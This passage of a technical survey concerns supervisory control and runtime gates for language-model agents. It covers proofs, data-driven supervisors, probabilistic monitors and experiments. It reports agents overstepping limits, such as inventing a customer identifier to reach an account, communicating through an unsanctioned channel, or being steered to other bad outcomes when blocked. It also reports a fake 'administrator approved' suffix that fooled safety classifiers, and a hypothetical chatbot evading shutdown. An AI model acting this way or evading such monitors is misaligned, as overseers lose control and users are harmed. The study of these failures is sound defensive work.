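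| A second language model checks each call | 24% | 98% |
| ContrAgent | 90% | 98% |

ContrAgent therefore stopped almost all the forbidden tasks while barely reducing the completion of permitted ones. The main drop was in healthcare, where the completion rate fell from 90% to 83% because the agent did not try again after receiving the message, although it could have. In the room example, by contrast, retries count against the supervisor.

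### What records of unsupervised runs cannot show

Developers often have records of an agent running without a supervisor. *What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) proves that checking which of the recorded proposals a supervisor would have refused can give a wrong estimate of its performance when refusals change what the agent proposes next.

Ray studies gates that rely on a fallible judge, usually a language model, to score each proposal. A gate that blocks more proposals lets fewer unsafe actions through but also stops more harmless ones. The proof compares two systems, A and B, that each make two proposals. The judge gives every proposal the same score. In both systems, the first proposal is unsafe with probability q, and if the gate allows it, the second is harmless. If the gate blocks the first proposal, the second is still harmless in A but is unsafe with probability p in B.

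Without a gate, no proposals are blocked, so the two systems produce identical records. A gate that must prevent every unsafe action has to block the first proposal in both, because the scores do not show whether that proposal is safe. In A, the gate can then allow the next proposal, but in B it must block that one too. The expected number of harmless proposals blocked is 1 − q in A and (1 − q) + (1 − p) in B. If p and q are both one half, this number is twice as high in B. A developer cannot determine from the ungated records and scores which system they have.

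Gu and Zhu avoid this problem by assuming a stationary proposer, meaning an agent that makes the same kinds of proposals after a refusal as before it. For such an agent, records of a state collected without the gate also show how it would respond to a refusal there. For any other agent, somebody has to run it with the gate on to find out. If the supervisor enforces an exact rule on an accurate model, no sequence of proposals can make it unsafe, so only the cost and usefulness are uncertain.

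When an agent tries again after a refusal, it can also become useful for the supervisor to remember earlier rounds. In Gu and Zhu's loop, a supervisor with this memory cannot achieve a lower cost than one that looks only at the current state, but Ray gives a two-step example in which memory helps. After a block, the next proposal always receives the same score, but it is unsafe with probability 0.6 if the blocked proposal scored high and 0.02 if it scored low. If at most 5% of runs may be unsafe, the best gate that remembers the earlier score blocks an average of 0.55 harmless proposals per run, compared with 0.86 for the best gate that uses only the current score and the step number, and 1.14 for the best fixed threshold.

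Ray also ran a seven-billion-parameter language-model agent on 389 test cases from the AgentDojo benchmark, with and without a gate, and compared the paired runs. Each case combines a user's task with an unauthorised outcome that the agent might produce. The table counts the pairs in which only one run ended in that outcome.

| Gate | Only the ungated run went wrong | Only the gated run went wrong |
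|---|---|---|
| Strict | 34 | 5 |
| Lenient | 29 | 22 |

If a gate only removed bad outcomes, the last column would contain only zeros. Ray concludes that blocking a call sometimes sent the agent towards a different bad outcome. The experiment is weaker evidence for this than the theorem, because the agent's behaviour varied between runs. Without any gate, 45 runs went wrong the first time Ray used these cases and 38 the second time, so some of the differences between paired runs may be due to chance.

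In a larger experiment with 949 runs per condition, the strict gate blocked 78% of the agent's calls, and task success fell from 25% to 18%. The lenient gate blocked 12%, and success fell only to 24%. In the 560 office-work runs, the ungated agent never produced the unauthorised outcome, but the strict gate still blocked 85% of calls and reduced task success from 26% to 16%.

The same difficulty affects tests that replay recorded runs. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* also evaluates ContrAgent this way, and the results are exact up to the first blocked call. After that, the evaluation counts the task as failed and the harm as prevented. A live agent might have found a permitted way to finish the task, or caused harm in a way the rules did not cover.

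## From a safe model to a safe system

A safe supervisor keeps the model out of its forbidden states. Whether it also protects the real system depends on how well the model describes that system. The model of Gu and Zhu's release agent has 32 states, but the running system includes every file, message, credential and service the agent can reach. Nobody can list all the states of such a system, so a program can't check its safety by searching through them.

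### Matching concrete states to model states

Gu and Zhu connect the two levels by pairing concrete states with model states. A concrete state x completely describes the running system, including all its data. The notation x ~ q means that the model state q correctly describes x. Many concrete states usually match the same model state. For example, the model state "approved but not yet deployed" describes the system whatever the approved patch contains.

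The pairing is a simulation relation if the model can match every move the system makes. Whenever x ~ q and the system can go from x to x′, the model must be able either to stay in q, with x′ ~ q, or to move by an event to some state q′ with x′ ~ q′.

The model must match every step the system can take, but it may also contain transitions the system never takes. A safety proof for such a model still holds for the system, though it also covers sequences that never happen. A missing transition is dangerous because the real system may take it, and the proof would not cover that case.

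Transitions that exist in the model but not in the real system can break nonblocking. For example, if the model contains an event that ends a freeze but nobody in the company can end one, the supervisor may rely on a way to finish that doesn't exist. Gu and Zhu's theorem guarantees that safety carries over to the running system, but it doesn't guarantee this for nonblocking.

### Four assumptions and a theorem

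The theorem concerns an agent whose proposals pass through a trusted component, which keeps a record of the current model state. Let x₀ and q₀ be the initial concrete and model states, and B the set of forbidden states. Gu and Zhu make four assumptions:

1. **Matching start.** The record is correct at the beginning, so x₀ ~ q₀.
2. **Matching steps.** Suppose x ~ q, where q is the recorded state. If the system carries out an accepted proposal or undergoes an outside event, and the component records this as the event σ, then δ(q, σ) describes the new concrete state. If the system takes an internal step, such as drafting a text, q still describes it.
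3. **Unsafe states are forbidden.** If x ~ q and q is not in B, then x is safe.
4. **Complete mediation.** Every consequential action that the agent causes happens only after the component has accepted it. The component also authenticates every outside event and records it as an uncontrollable event that is possible in the current model state. All other steps are internal.

**Theorem.** If these assumptions hold and the supervisor is safe in the model, the running system never reaches an unsafe concrete state.

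Let xₖ be the concrete state after k steps and qₖ the recorded model state. The proof shows by induction that xₖ ~ qₖ and that the closed loop can reach qₖ in the model.

- At the start, x₀ ~ q₀ by the first assumption, and the closed loop can reach q₀ because it begins there.
- Suppose the claim holds after k steps. By the fourth assumption, the next step is internal, an accepted action or a recorded outside event. An internal step leaves the record unchanged, and qₖ still describes the system by the second assumption.
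- If the next step is an accepted action, the component has checked that the corresponding event σ is possible and that the supervisor allows it. If it is an outside event, σ is possible and uncontrollable, so the supervisor can't disable it. In both cases the closed loop can reach qₖ₊₁ = δ(qₖ, σ), and the second assumption gives xₖ₊₁ ~ qₖ₊₁.

The supervisor is safe, so no qₖ is forbidden. By the third assumption, every xₖ is therefore safe.

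The proof covers every sequence of proposals, but Gu and Zhu show that it needs all of the assumptions. For each assumption, the table gives a failure that can occur when only that assumption is false. It lists the two parts of the fourth assumption separately.

| Assumption that fails | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| Matching start | The record begins with an approval that no human gave, and the agent uses it. |
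| Matching steps | The component mistakes a call that deletes live data for one that deletes test data. |
| Unsafe states are forbidden | A credential leaks, but the designer has not forbidden the model states that describe a leak. |
| The agent's actions pass through the component | The agent calls a service directly, without the component's permission. |
| The component records outside events | An incident freezes releases, but the component never learns of it and accepts a release. |

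### Meeting the assumptions in practice

The designer has to satisfy the first and third assumptions when writing the model. The model must include every fact about the system's operation that safety depends on, and no program can detect a missing fact.

The second assumption depends on the software that translates between the agent's calls and the model's events. Gu and Zhu consider this interface the part most prone to error. The component must also handle proposals and outside events one at a time, since two agents could otherwise both pass a check for the same unused approval. An accepted action and its entry in the record must take effect together, with no outside event in between, and the component must record an outside event only after it has happened.

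Actions that take time are hard to fit into this scheme. In *Harnessing Embodied Agents*, Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026) simulated robots and other physical agents whose conditions could drift during an action. Without monitoring during execution, unsafe actions always continued after such a drift, while with monitoring 22.2% continued. Methods that only checked actions beforehand stopped unauthorised actions as well as the new system did, but they detected no violations during execution, whereas the new system detected 61.3%. A supervisor needs a model that treats drift as a separate event and a way to respond before the action ends.

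To satisfy the first part of the fourth assumption, a designer can run the agent in a sandbox, an environment that restricts what its programs can reach. A trusted broker can also hold the credentials that the tools need, so that the agent cannot use them on its own. Outside events are harder, because a sandbox cannot make anyone report them. Gu and Zhu divide them by source:

- The result of an accepted call returns to the component that made the call.
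- A human decision can be made through the component, so that it has no effect anywhere else.
- Any other event, such as an incident, needs a source that reports it over an authenticated channel.

Reports of the last kind must arrive before the component accepts the next action. The component raises an alert when it detects an event that the model rules out, so it raises none for an event it never detects. A late report may not trigger the alert either, because the event may still be possible in the recorded state. Gu and Zhu therefore suggest that the component check for a freeze immediately before it accepts a release.

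The model may also omit a channel. For example, METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found that about 1,200 agents meant to be isolated from one another had communicated through an unsanctioned message board.

A monitor can detect some failed assumptions while the system runs. The contracts in *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* specify separately what the environment must do and what the agent must guarantee if it does, so when something goes wrong, an engineer can tell whether the environment broke an assumption or the agent broke its guarantee. This works only for conditions that someone has written down and that the monitor can observe.

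### Designing a supervisor from recorded behaviour

A designer who doesn't know which transitions the plant has could include every conceivable one. The resulting supervisor would be safe, but it might have to prevent almost everything. Liu and colleagues determine how much a designer needs to know to do better. They compute a supervisor directly from three finite sets of strings, without first choosing a model of the plant:

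- D contains sequences of events that somebody has observed.
- Dₘ contains observed sequences that completed a task.
- D⁻ contains sequences that the designer knows to be impossible, such as a machine producing output before anyone has switched it on.

A plant is consistent with these data if it can generate every string in D, marks every string in Dₘ and can't generate any string in D⁻. There may be infinitely many such plants. Since the data don't determine which one is real, the supervisor has to work for all of them.

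Let K be the set of strings in Dₘ that the designer's rule allows, and suppose it is not empty. The data are sufficient to enforce K exactly when, for every string s in K̄ and every uncontrollable event σ,

sσ ∈ K̄ ∪ D⁻

The ordinary controllability condition applies only to the uncontrollable events that the plant can produce after s. Here the plant is unknown, so the designer must assume that any uncontrollable event can happen unless D⁻ rules it out.

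If the condition holds, every uncontrollable event that a consistent plant can produce after a string in K̄ leads to another string in K̄, so K is controllable. If the condition fails for some s and σ, the plant that can generate every string except those in D⁻ and their continuations is still consistent with the data. This plant can produce σ after s, which takes it outside K̄, and no supervisor can prevent this because σ is uncontrollable.

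The condition also implies that recordings alone are never enough if the plant has an uncontrollable event. Because the data are finite, K̄ has a longest string. Adding an uncontrollable event to it gives a string too long to belong to K̄, so the designer must know that this string is impossible.

Liu and colleagues illustrate the method with the robot that must avoid location 6, this time with an unknown map. Its only uncontrollable event is the disturbance d. In the first data set, the robot reaches its goal by a, d, f and by b, c, f. K therefore contains these two routes, and K̄ contains their seven prefixes. Appending d to each prefix gives seven strings to check. One, ad, belongs to K̄, and the designer knows that the other six are impossible. A supervisor can therefore enforce the two routes in every consistent plant.

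In the second data set, the successful routes are a, c, b and b, c, f, and somebody has also observed a, c, d. Two checks fail:

- The string acd breaks the rule, and the observation proves that it can happen. Further data can't remove this problem.
- Nobody has observed ad or shown that it is impossible. Some consistent plants can generate it and others can't.

A designer can then look for a smaller set of routes that passes. Liu and colleagues prove that a largest such set always exists, though it may be empty, and compute it with a version of the deletion algorithm. For the second data set, the largest such set contains only b, c, f, so the supervisor must disable a at the start.

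Collecting more observations does not always help, because a newly observed route adds strings to K̄, and the designer must then know which uncontrollable events can follow each one. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, more complex plants and more uncontrollable events required better knowledge of what was impossible.

The guarantee covers every consistent plant and involves no probabilities, but it depends on D⁻ being correct. A designer may know that a tool can't return a result before anyone has called it. However, an event's absence from the recordings does not show that the event is impossible.

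### How far the plant may deviate

A designer with a model and a finished supervisor can instead calculate which model errors the supervisor would tolerate. *NeuroSymbolic Robustness Analysis for Discrete Systems with Respect to Transition Deviations*, from June 2026, represents an error as a set of transitions that the real plant has and the model lacks. The supervisor tolerates the error if the closed loop stays safe with these transitions added to the model.

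The supervisor's robustness is the collection of the largest sets of extra transitions it tolerates. The supervisor also tolerates every subset of these sets, because removing transitions can't make a safe system unsafe. Checking transitions one at a time would miss some unsafe sets, because two transitions that are harmless alone may be unsafe together. One may lead to a state that the system could not previously reach, and the other may lead from there to a forbidden state.

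There are usually far too many sets of transitions to check. The paper's first example is a machine that puts parts into a buffer with room for one. The model has six states and three events, which gives 6 × 3 × 6 = 108 possible transitions. Seven are already in the model, and the other 101 can be combined into 2¹⁰¹ sets. Many of these transitions make no physical sense, such as the machine delivering a part it never received.

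The researchers therefore gave a language model the automata and a description of the system and asked it to list realistic faults. A program then checked every subset of that list. They tested this method on the machine, the Therac-25 radiation therapy machine, and a protocol for sending messages over unreliable channels. The table also shows how many of the listed transitions they judged realistic.

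| System | Conceivable transitions | GPT-5.2: listed (realistic) | Claude Sonnet 4.5: listed (realistic) | Realistic and on both lists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine and buffer | 108 | 18 (16) | 26 (14) | 13 |
| Therac-25 | 64 | 9 (6) | 21 (8) | 5 |
| Message protocol | 2,048 | 16 (10) | 168 (60) | 5 |

GPT-5.2's list for the machine had a single largest tolerated set, containing 15 of the 18 transitions. Each of the other three therefore breaks the rule even on its own. In one of them, a release from the buffer fails and the part stays inside. The supervisor then records the buffer as empty and lets another part enter the machine, and the buffer overflows.

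The Therac-25 gave patients radiation overdoses, some of them fatal. Its X-ray beam must fire only when a turntable is in the right position. The analysis found that the operator could press enter repeatedly without breaking this rule, but the rule could fail if the operator chose the electron beam by mistake and then changed the selection. According to the paper, this sequence led to the real accidents. The supervisor tolerated the other kinds of fault on GPT-5.2's list, seven of nine transitions in all.

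The analysis found two largest tolerated sets for the protocol. They included the loss, duplication and corruption of messages, which the protocol's designers intended it to withstand.

The program's method limits it to short lists, because each added transition doubles the number of subsets. A list of 18 has 262,144 subsets, and a list of 26 has over 67 million. The program had not finished after 24 hours on Claude's lists for the machine and the protocol.

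The result is as certain for the listed transitions as the original safety proof. It doesn't cover faults missing from the list. The two language models often disagreed, and GPT-5.2's list for the protocol lacked 55 of the 60 realistic transitions on Claude's list. A supervisor could therefore tolerate everything on one list and still fail because of an ordinary fault.

### Estimating the probability of a violation

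For some plants, no useful supervisor can guard against every possible transition, however rare. For example, if another car could swerve into an autonomous car at any time, a rule against collisions may require the autonomous car never to drive. A developer may then prefer to estimate how likely a violation is and intervene when the risk becomes too high.

A Markov chain is a model in which the next state depends only on the current one, with fixed probabilities. Let P(s, s′) be the probability of going from s to s′, and r(s) the probability of ever reaching an unsafe state from s. Then r(s) is 1 if s is unsafe and 0 if no path leads from s to an unsafe state. For every other state,

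r(s) = Σ P(s, s′) r(s′)

where the sum runs over all possible next states. Suppose an agent has a 10% chance of entering an unsafe state, a 60% chance of finishing safely and a 30% chance of staying where it is. Then r = 0.1 + 0.3r, so r = 1/7, or about 14%. The risk is higher than 10% because the agent may face the same danger again.

Wang, Poskitt and colleagues (2026), in *ProbGuard*, learn such a chain from an agent's recorded runs. The designer first chooses some yes-or-no conditions, such as whether a stove is on, whether the agent is in the kitchen and whether it has been away too long. Each combination of answers is a state. If the recordings contain nᵢ transitions from state i, of which nᵢⱼ lead to state j, the estimated probability is

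(nᵢⱼ + 1) / (nᵢ + kᵢ)

Here kᵢ is the number of transitions from i that the designer has not ruled out. Adding 1 to each count keeps the chain from treating a transition as impossible just because it is missing from the recordings. As with D⁻, the designer still has to specify which transitions really are impossible.

While the agent runs, ProbGuard looks up 1 − r(s), the probability that the agent will stay safe from its current state s. If this probability falls below a threshold, ProbGuard can stop the agent or add a warning to its prompt.

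Wang, Poskitt and colleagues tested ProbGuard on simulated driving with Apollo, a driving system that does not use a language model. Seven scenarios ended in a collision or a traffic violation. The researchers also measured how often ProbGuard raised an alarm in scenarios that stayed safe.

| Threshold | Average warning time, by scenario | False alarms in safe scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.01 to 15.84 seconds | 0% |
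| 0.5 | 0.01 to 23.02 seconds | 75% |
| 0.7 | 0.77 to 38.66 seconds | 100% |

At the highest threshold, ProbGuard also raised an alarm in every safe scenario, so the long warning times at that threshold are weak evidence that it can recognise danger. At the lowest threshold, it raised no false alarms, but in three of the seven scenarios the warning came less than a second before the violation.

The second test used an agent based on GPT-4o-mini that carried out simulated household tasks.

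| Response to a predicted risk | Threshold | Unsafe outcomes | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 40.6% | 59.4% |
| Stop the agent | 0.3 | 29.2% | 49.0% |
| Stop the agent | 0.5 | 21.4% | 41.1% |
| Stop the agent | 0.7 | 5.2% | 20.3% |
| Stop the agent | 0.9 | 2.6% | 10.4% |
| Warn the agent | 0.9 | 14.1% | 47.7% |

Stopping the agent at the strictest threshold prevented most unsafe outcomes, but also most of the useful work. With a warning at the same threshold instead, the agent completed almost as many tasks as under the most lenient stopping rule, with half as many unsafe outcomes. However, a warning is only text in the prompt, and the agent can ignore it.

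This method's guarantee is statistical. Given enough recorded runs, the estimated probability is within ε of the true one with confidence at least 1 − δ. For ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, Wang, Poskitt and colleagues calculate that the household chains need between 530 and about 100,000 runs. The driving chains need between 185 and 1,016, but only with a simpler estimate that gives unobserved transitions a probability of zero. The tests used 30 runs for each task or scenario, so their results show how the monitor performed in practice but do not carry this guarantee.

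More runs would not correct a badly chosen set of states. If the states leave out something that affects the risk, such as the agent's earlier actions, one state combines situations with different risks. The statistical bound covers errors from limited sampling, but not this kind.

The recorded runs must also resemble the ones the monitor will face. As with Ray's gates, a warning may change what the agent does next. An attacker can cause a larger change by making the agent repeatedly choose an action that was rare in the recordings. The estimated risk may then be far too low, but Gu and Zhu's theorem still applies if its four assumptions hold.

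## What forbidden states can and cannot express

Even a supervisor that meets all of Gu and Zhu's assumptions protects a system only from the states its designer has forbidden. Some requirements cannot be expressed as forbidden states. Others can, but no program can reliably detect when the system has entered one of those states.

### Rules that a definite event breaks

Forbidden states can express a rule only if every violation shows up after finitely many events. Computer scientists call such a rule a safety property. Ray uses the standard definition for infinite sequences of actions. Let P be the set of sequences the rule allows. P is a safety property if every sequence outside P begins with a finite string that has no continuation in P. Such a string is called a bad prefix, and no later action can repair the violation.

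The rule that no release may go live during a freeze is a safety property, because publishing during a freeze completes a bad prefix. The rule that every payment is eventually confirmed is not a safety property. A sequence in which a payment is never confirmed breaks this rule, but a confirmation could still follow at every point in the sequence, so there is no state to forbid.

A deadline turns the second rule into a safety property. If a confirmation must come before the next payment, a second payment without one is a definite violation. Without a deadline, the designer can mark only the states in which no payment is waiting for confirmation. A nonblocking supervisor then keeps confirmation possible but does not guarantee it.

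The term "safety property" refers only to the form of a rule. It covers a ban on sending email on Sundays, which may harm nobody if broken, but not the requirement that someone eventually answers every emergency call, on which lives may depend.

### What a gate can enforce

*Runtime enforcement* is the usual name in computer science for blocking a program's actions as it runs. *VIGIL* (2026), which describes a system for enforcing rules on agents' tool calls, cites a classical result by Schneider that monitors of this kind can enforce only safety properties. Ray proves a version for gates that must decide before an irreversible action, such as a payment, takes effect. The gate has to meet two demands:

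- **Soundness:** whatever the agent proposes, the actions that the gate lets through obey the rule.
- **Transparency:** if the agent's proposals obey the rule, the gate lets each of them through unchanged and without delay.

Ray's theorem applies to rules that at least one sequence obeys. A gate can meet both demands for such a rule exactly when the rule is a safety property and a program can decide whether a finite string is still acceptable. If the gate has only a particular kind of memory, such as a fixed number of registers and some counters, that memory must be enough to make the decision.

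One direction of the proof constructs the gate. The gate runs the program that recognises acceptable strings and blocks an action exactly when that action would complete a bad prefix. It therefore prevents every violation and never interferes with an agent that obeys the rule.

For the other direction, suppose that a gate is both sound and transparent for a rule that is not a safety property. Some sequence x then breaks the rule without having a bad prefix, so every finite prefix of x also begins a sequence that obeys the rule. If the agent proposes the actions of x one at a time, transparency therefore requires the gate to allow each one. The gate then allows all of x, which contradicts soundness.

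This argument works only if soundness means that the whole infinite sequence obeys the rule. Ray's formal definition concerns only bad prefixes, and the confirmation rule has no bad prefixes, so a gate that allowed everything would count as sound for that rule.

A gate could enforce the confirmation rule by refusing all payments, but it would also refuse payments that someone was going to confirm. A device that can hold a payment until the confirmation arrives avoids this problem, but this approach only helps when the action can wait. Ray shows that such devices, called edit automata, can enforce strictly more rules than gates can.

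The theorem needs no controllability condition because the gate can block any action. If some events are uncontrollable, a rule can be a safety property and still be unenforceable, as the rule against breakdowns was for the three-state machine.

### Three rules for a payments assistant

Ray's running example is an assistant that sends emails and transfers money for a user. It has three rules:

1. It must never email personal data to a recipient who is not on the approved list.
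2. Its transfers to any one recipient must never exceed a fixed total per day.
3. After the user revokes its access, it must send nothing more.

All three are safety properties. A program can enforce the third with a single yes-or-no variable. The second requires a running total for each recipient and day, and a clock that the agent cannot change. The first requires only a list of recipients and a way to tell whether an email contains personal data, but recognising personal data takes judgement, because a name and a date that are harmless in one message may reveal a medical appointment in another.

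Before using a rule, a designer may want to know whether it could ever block anything, since a mistake may have left it without effect. Ray proves that no program can answer this for all rules whose memory includes two counters that the rule can increase, decrease and test for zero. Two such counters are enough to simulate any computer program. Ray constructs a rule that forbids the state in which the simulated program halts, so deciding whether the rule can ever block anything would solve the halting problem. The gate can still enforce such a rule exactly, because it only has to update the counters and check the current state.

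The question becomes decidable if counters can only go up and the rule compares each counter only with constants. A program can then answer it with a polynomial amount of memory, for two reasons. First, totals above the largest constant all have the same effect, so a cap of 100 requires only 102 values: the numbers from 0 to 100 and "more than 100". Second, each recipient has a separate total, so the program can determine whether any violation is possible by considering a single recipient alone.

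Ray's spending cap and revocation rule both satisfy these restrictions. The rule that deployments never exceed approvals does not, because it compares two counts. Allowing such comparisons in general can make the question undecidable again, even if no counter ever goes down.

### When a classifier decides which state the system is in

To enforce the rule about personal data, the gate can use a classifier, often another language model, to label each email. The supervisor's proof then guarantees only that the assistant never sends an email labelled as containing personal data to an unapproved recipient. If the classifier misses some personal data, the model records a permitted state while the real system is in a forbidden one, so the simulation relation between the model and the system fails.

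Small error rates add up over a run. Suppose the classifier misses a violation with probability β, independently each time, and the agent attempts a violation at each of H steps. The probability that at least one gets through is

1 − (1 − β)ᴴ

With β = 5% and H = 20, this is about 64%. An exact rule would stop every attempt.

Ray shows that for a given amount of information there is a best possible trade-off between missing violations and blocking harmless emails. Combining or wrapping classifiers that use the same information cannot improve on it.

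A designer can still guarantee a limit on the risk. Ray applies a statistical method called conformal risk control, which uses examples of known violations to choose the threshold score at which the gate blocks. If the method keeps the miss rate per step at δ/H, the probability that a run of H steps is unsafe is at most δ. This probability is an average over possible sets of examples and future runs, and the guarantee holds only if the violations in use resemble the examples. For δ = 5% and 20 steps, the miss rate per step must be at most 0.25%. With n examples, the method blocks everything if the required rate is below 1/(n + 1), so the designer needs at least 399 known violations before the gate can let anything through.

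Ray tested 23 classifiers on 132 task descriptions from AgentDojo, 35 of which were violations. Each test used half the examples to set the threshold. That half contained too few violations for a target of 5%, so all 23 gates blocked everything. For a target of 10%, a gate based on Gemma-2-9B missed 1% of violations but blocked 78% of legitimate tasks.

An attacker can also change the text the classifier reads. Ray added a short suffix claiming that an administrator had already approved the action. At a fixed threshold, this raised the miss rate by 20 to 60 percentage points for eight of the 11 classifiers tested. If an attack can raise the miss rate by at most η at any threshold, the limit on unsafe runs rises from δ to δ + Hη. With η = 20%, this limit exceeds 100% after five steps and no longer guarantees anything.

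A designer who needs an exact guarantee can replace the rule with a stricter one that requires no judgement, such as a ban on all emails to unapproved recipients. The ban prevents any leak of personal data by email to those recipients, but it also blocks all harmless messages to them.

### Blocking unsafe actions and completing tasks safely

A gate that blocks every forbidden action may still leave the user with an unfinished task. In *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026) reviewed 38 studies on specifying, checking and enforcing rules for language-model agents. They call the gap between safe actions and safely completed tasks the most consequential finding in the enforcement literature. In one study, a gate blocked 94% of unsafe actions, yet agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both correctly and safely in most settings. Dantas and colleagues give this evidence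 their lowest certainty rating because it comes from a single, unreplicated study in a narrow field.

The figures come from *The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026), which tested two open models on simulated customer-service tasks. The language model that proposed each action also checked it against the rules, under a separate prompt. This check caught 94% of the rule-breaking actions that the larger model, GPT-OSS-20B, proposed in retail tasks. The table compares the agents with and without the check.

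| Model and field | All completed tasks: without → with | Safely completed tasks: without → with |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 22.7% → 23.3% | 0.0% → 0.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, retail | 21.2% → 21.5% | 0.0% → 0.6% |
| GLM-4-9B, airline | 28.7% → 25.3% | 0.7% → 4.7% |
| GLM-4-9B, retail | 4.9% → 5.5% | 2.6% → 2.9% |

In the study by Dantas and colleagues, blocking did little to help the agents finish safely. The rate of safe completion (SSR) was already close to zero without the check, and it stayed the same or rose slightly with it. The table therefore does not support their summary that "Enforcement reduces SSR".

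One undetected violation makes a whole run unsafe, so a check can catch most bad proposals and still leave almost no runs safe. The larger model's most common violation in retail was inventing an identifier. In one unguarded run, a customer hesitated to give personal details, so the agent looked up "John Doe" with the postcode 12345. The system accepted these details and gave the agent access to an account. A language model that reads only the text of a call may not notice an invented identifier. Sah and colleagues propose a programmed check that rejects any identifier that no earlier tool call has retrieved. This rule is a safety property that a machine can enforce without judgement.

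The check also had a loophole. After three refusals in one turn, the system carried out the agent's last proposal anyway. This happened in only 28 runs, so it explains little of the result.

Exact rules have given better results. In *LEANGUARD*, Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) wrote rules for similar tasks in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, and proved that their gate enforces the rules as written. They tested five Qwen models with 0.8 to 27 billion parameters.

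| | No gate | Gate that only refuses | Gate that explains refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forbidden calls carried out | at least 33 | 0 | 0 |
| Tasks completed | 72.7% | 68.9% | 70.9% |
| Runs that a language model judged to break the full policy | 9.7% | 5.6% | 6.5% |

Compared with a bare refusal, the explanations raised task completion for four of the five models. Dantas and colleagues also describe Agent-C, which makes the model generate a permitted call instead of a forbidden one. With GPT-5, compliance rose from 83.7% to 100% and task success from 66.1% to 70.6%. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) reports that simple checks on a call's arguments and the database can raise task success when they prevent a wrong change that would make the task impossible.

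These results fit the theory. "The agent completes the task" is a safety property only if it has a deadline, and a gate cannot make an agent propose the right next step.

### The argument that alignment needs control theory

Alignment research aims to make AI systems act as people intend. Perrier (2025), in *Out of Control*, argues that formal control theory should be central to it. The argument has four main premises:

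1. Much alignment research consists of observations about particular models. The results are hard to compare or generalise, and they do not prove that a system is safe in conditions nobody has tested.
2. Researchers intervene at many levels, from hardware and training to regulation, without a common account of how these interventions affect one another.
3. Control theory offers methods for modelling a system, designing a controller and proving limits on what can happen, even when the system is noisy or only partly known.
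4. Governments and regulators will need assurances of this kind.

Perrier concludes that alignment researchers should use these methods and organise their work in an "Alignment Control Stack" of ten layers, from physical hardware to society. The controller in each layer would guarantee a property of that layer's behaviour, such as a limit on the states it can reach. Designers of the layer above could then rely on this guarantee.

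The experiments with gates support the first premise, since records of an agent without a gate cannot show how it will respond to one. The second and fourth premises are plausible but are not reasons to choose control theory in particular. The argument therefore depends mostly on the third, and the methods it refers to give guarantees only for systems that someone can model well enough.

Perrier illustrates the approach with a toy model of training. Let w be the list of a model's weights, u the change that a controller makes to them at each step, and y a score for some aspect of the model's behaviour, such as toxicity. With random noise ξ and v,

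wₜ₊₁ = wₜ − uₜ + ξₜ and yₜ = cᵀwₜ + vₜ

Standard methods then find the changes that keep the score near a target with the least control effort. But the example assumes that the score depends linearly on the weights and that the designer knows the coefficients c. For a large language model, finding a usable relation between weights and behaviour is a major unsolved problem.

Perrier answers the objection that such systems are too complex to model by arguing that stochastic and robust control exist to deal with uncertainty, so even approximate models can provide useful limits. This is true if someone can establish how far the real system may depart from the model. Perrier also answers the objection that AI systems exploit badly stated goals, arguing that control theory can design for the worst case. That helps with uncertainty about the system, but less with a rule that leaves out what people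 care about, as with the lane-change supervisor that copied one variable into another and still satisfied its rule in every case.

Perrier argues mainly for optimal and stochastic control, which use cost functions and probabilities. Supervisory control needs a different kind of model, which describes only the agent's actions and their effects, not its weights. The designer therefore doesn't have to model the inside of a neural network, but still has to describe the world in which the agent acts.

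### Harms that nobody has listed

Manheim and Homewood (2025) argue in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* that control requires either predefined limits or a human who can judge each action in time. Limits alone are enough only if the designer formalises every relevant system and situation. Engineers routinely do this for fuel injection pumps, but Manheim and Homewood consider it impossible when the context can change or the range of actions is open, at least until researchers develop reliable formal models of the world.

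An agent that can browse the web, write programs and contact people has an open-ended range of actions. Its designer can forbid known harms, such as deleting a backup, but cannot list every way a program or message might hurt someone. The deletion algorithm doesn't help complete the list, because it works backwards from the forbidden states the designer supplies.

Harm can also come from actions that the rules permit. *OSGuard* (2026), a safety benchmark for agents that operate a computer, includes a task in which the user asks an agent to clear the YouTube history from a browser. The agent can complete the task by deleting only the YouTube entries or by deleting other sites' entries as well, and the rules permit deleting history in both cases. A designer who anticipates this problem can add a rule that protects the other entries, and the benchmark's own checks do something similar, so the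 objection concerns cases that no designer has anticipated.

Sankar and colleagues give a rough measure of the remaining gap in a much narrower setting. Their gate blocked every call that its rules forbade, yet a language-model judge found a breach of the full written policy in 5.6% to 6.5% of runs. The formal rules covered only the part of the policy that a program could check at a tool call. The judge makes mistakes, so the true rate may be higher or lower.

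### When the agent influences the human

Supervisory control treats a human's decision as an uncontrollable event. The safety proof covers both approval and refusal, so an agent cannot reach a forbidden state by persuading the human to choose either one. But an approval obtained by deception leads to the same model state as an informed one. To forbid releases approved through deception, the model would have to record what the human understood, which the supervisor usually cannot observe.

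Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, define what human control requires when the agent can influence the human. In their model, the agent first makes a decision that may affect whether the human asks it to shut down. It then decides how to respond to the request. Their example is a chatbot trained to keep people talking, which could steer the conversation so that the user never wants to leave, or open a new window when the user asks it to stop. They define three conditions:

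- **Obedience:** if the human requests a shutdown, the system shuts down with certainty. This must also hold for requests that the human would not in fact have made.
- **Vigilance:** the human requests a shutdown whenever, given what they know, letting the agent continue has a worse expected outcome than stopping it.
- **Caution:** shutting the agent down leaves the human no worse off, on average, than a chosen neutral level. Otherwise the agent could avoid shutdown by making itself indispensable.

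If all three hold, the expected outcome for the human is at least neutral. When the human is vigilant, an obedient agent shuts down unless continuing is expected to be no worse than shutting down, and caution ensures that shutting down is acceptable on average.

A gate can enforce a large part of obedience. Like Ray's revocation rule, it can block every tool call after a shutdown request, including calls from any agents the first one has started, if those calls also go through the gate. The designer still has to define what counts as a shutdown, since, as Carey and Everitt point out, simply switching off a system that runs an electricity network could be dangerous.

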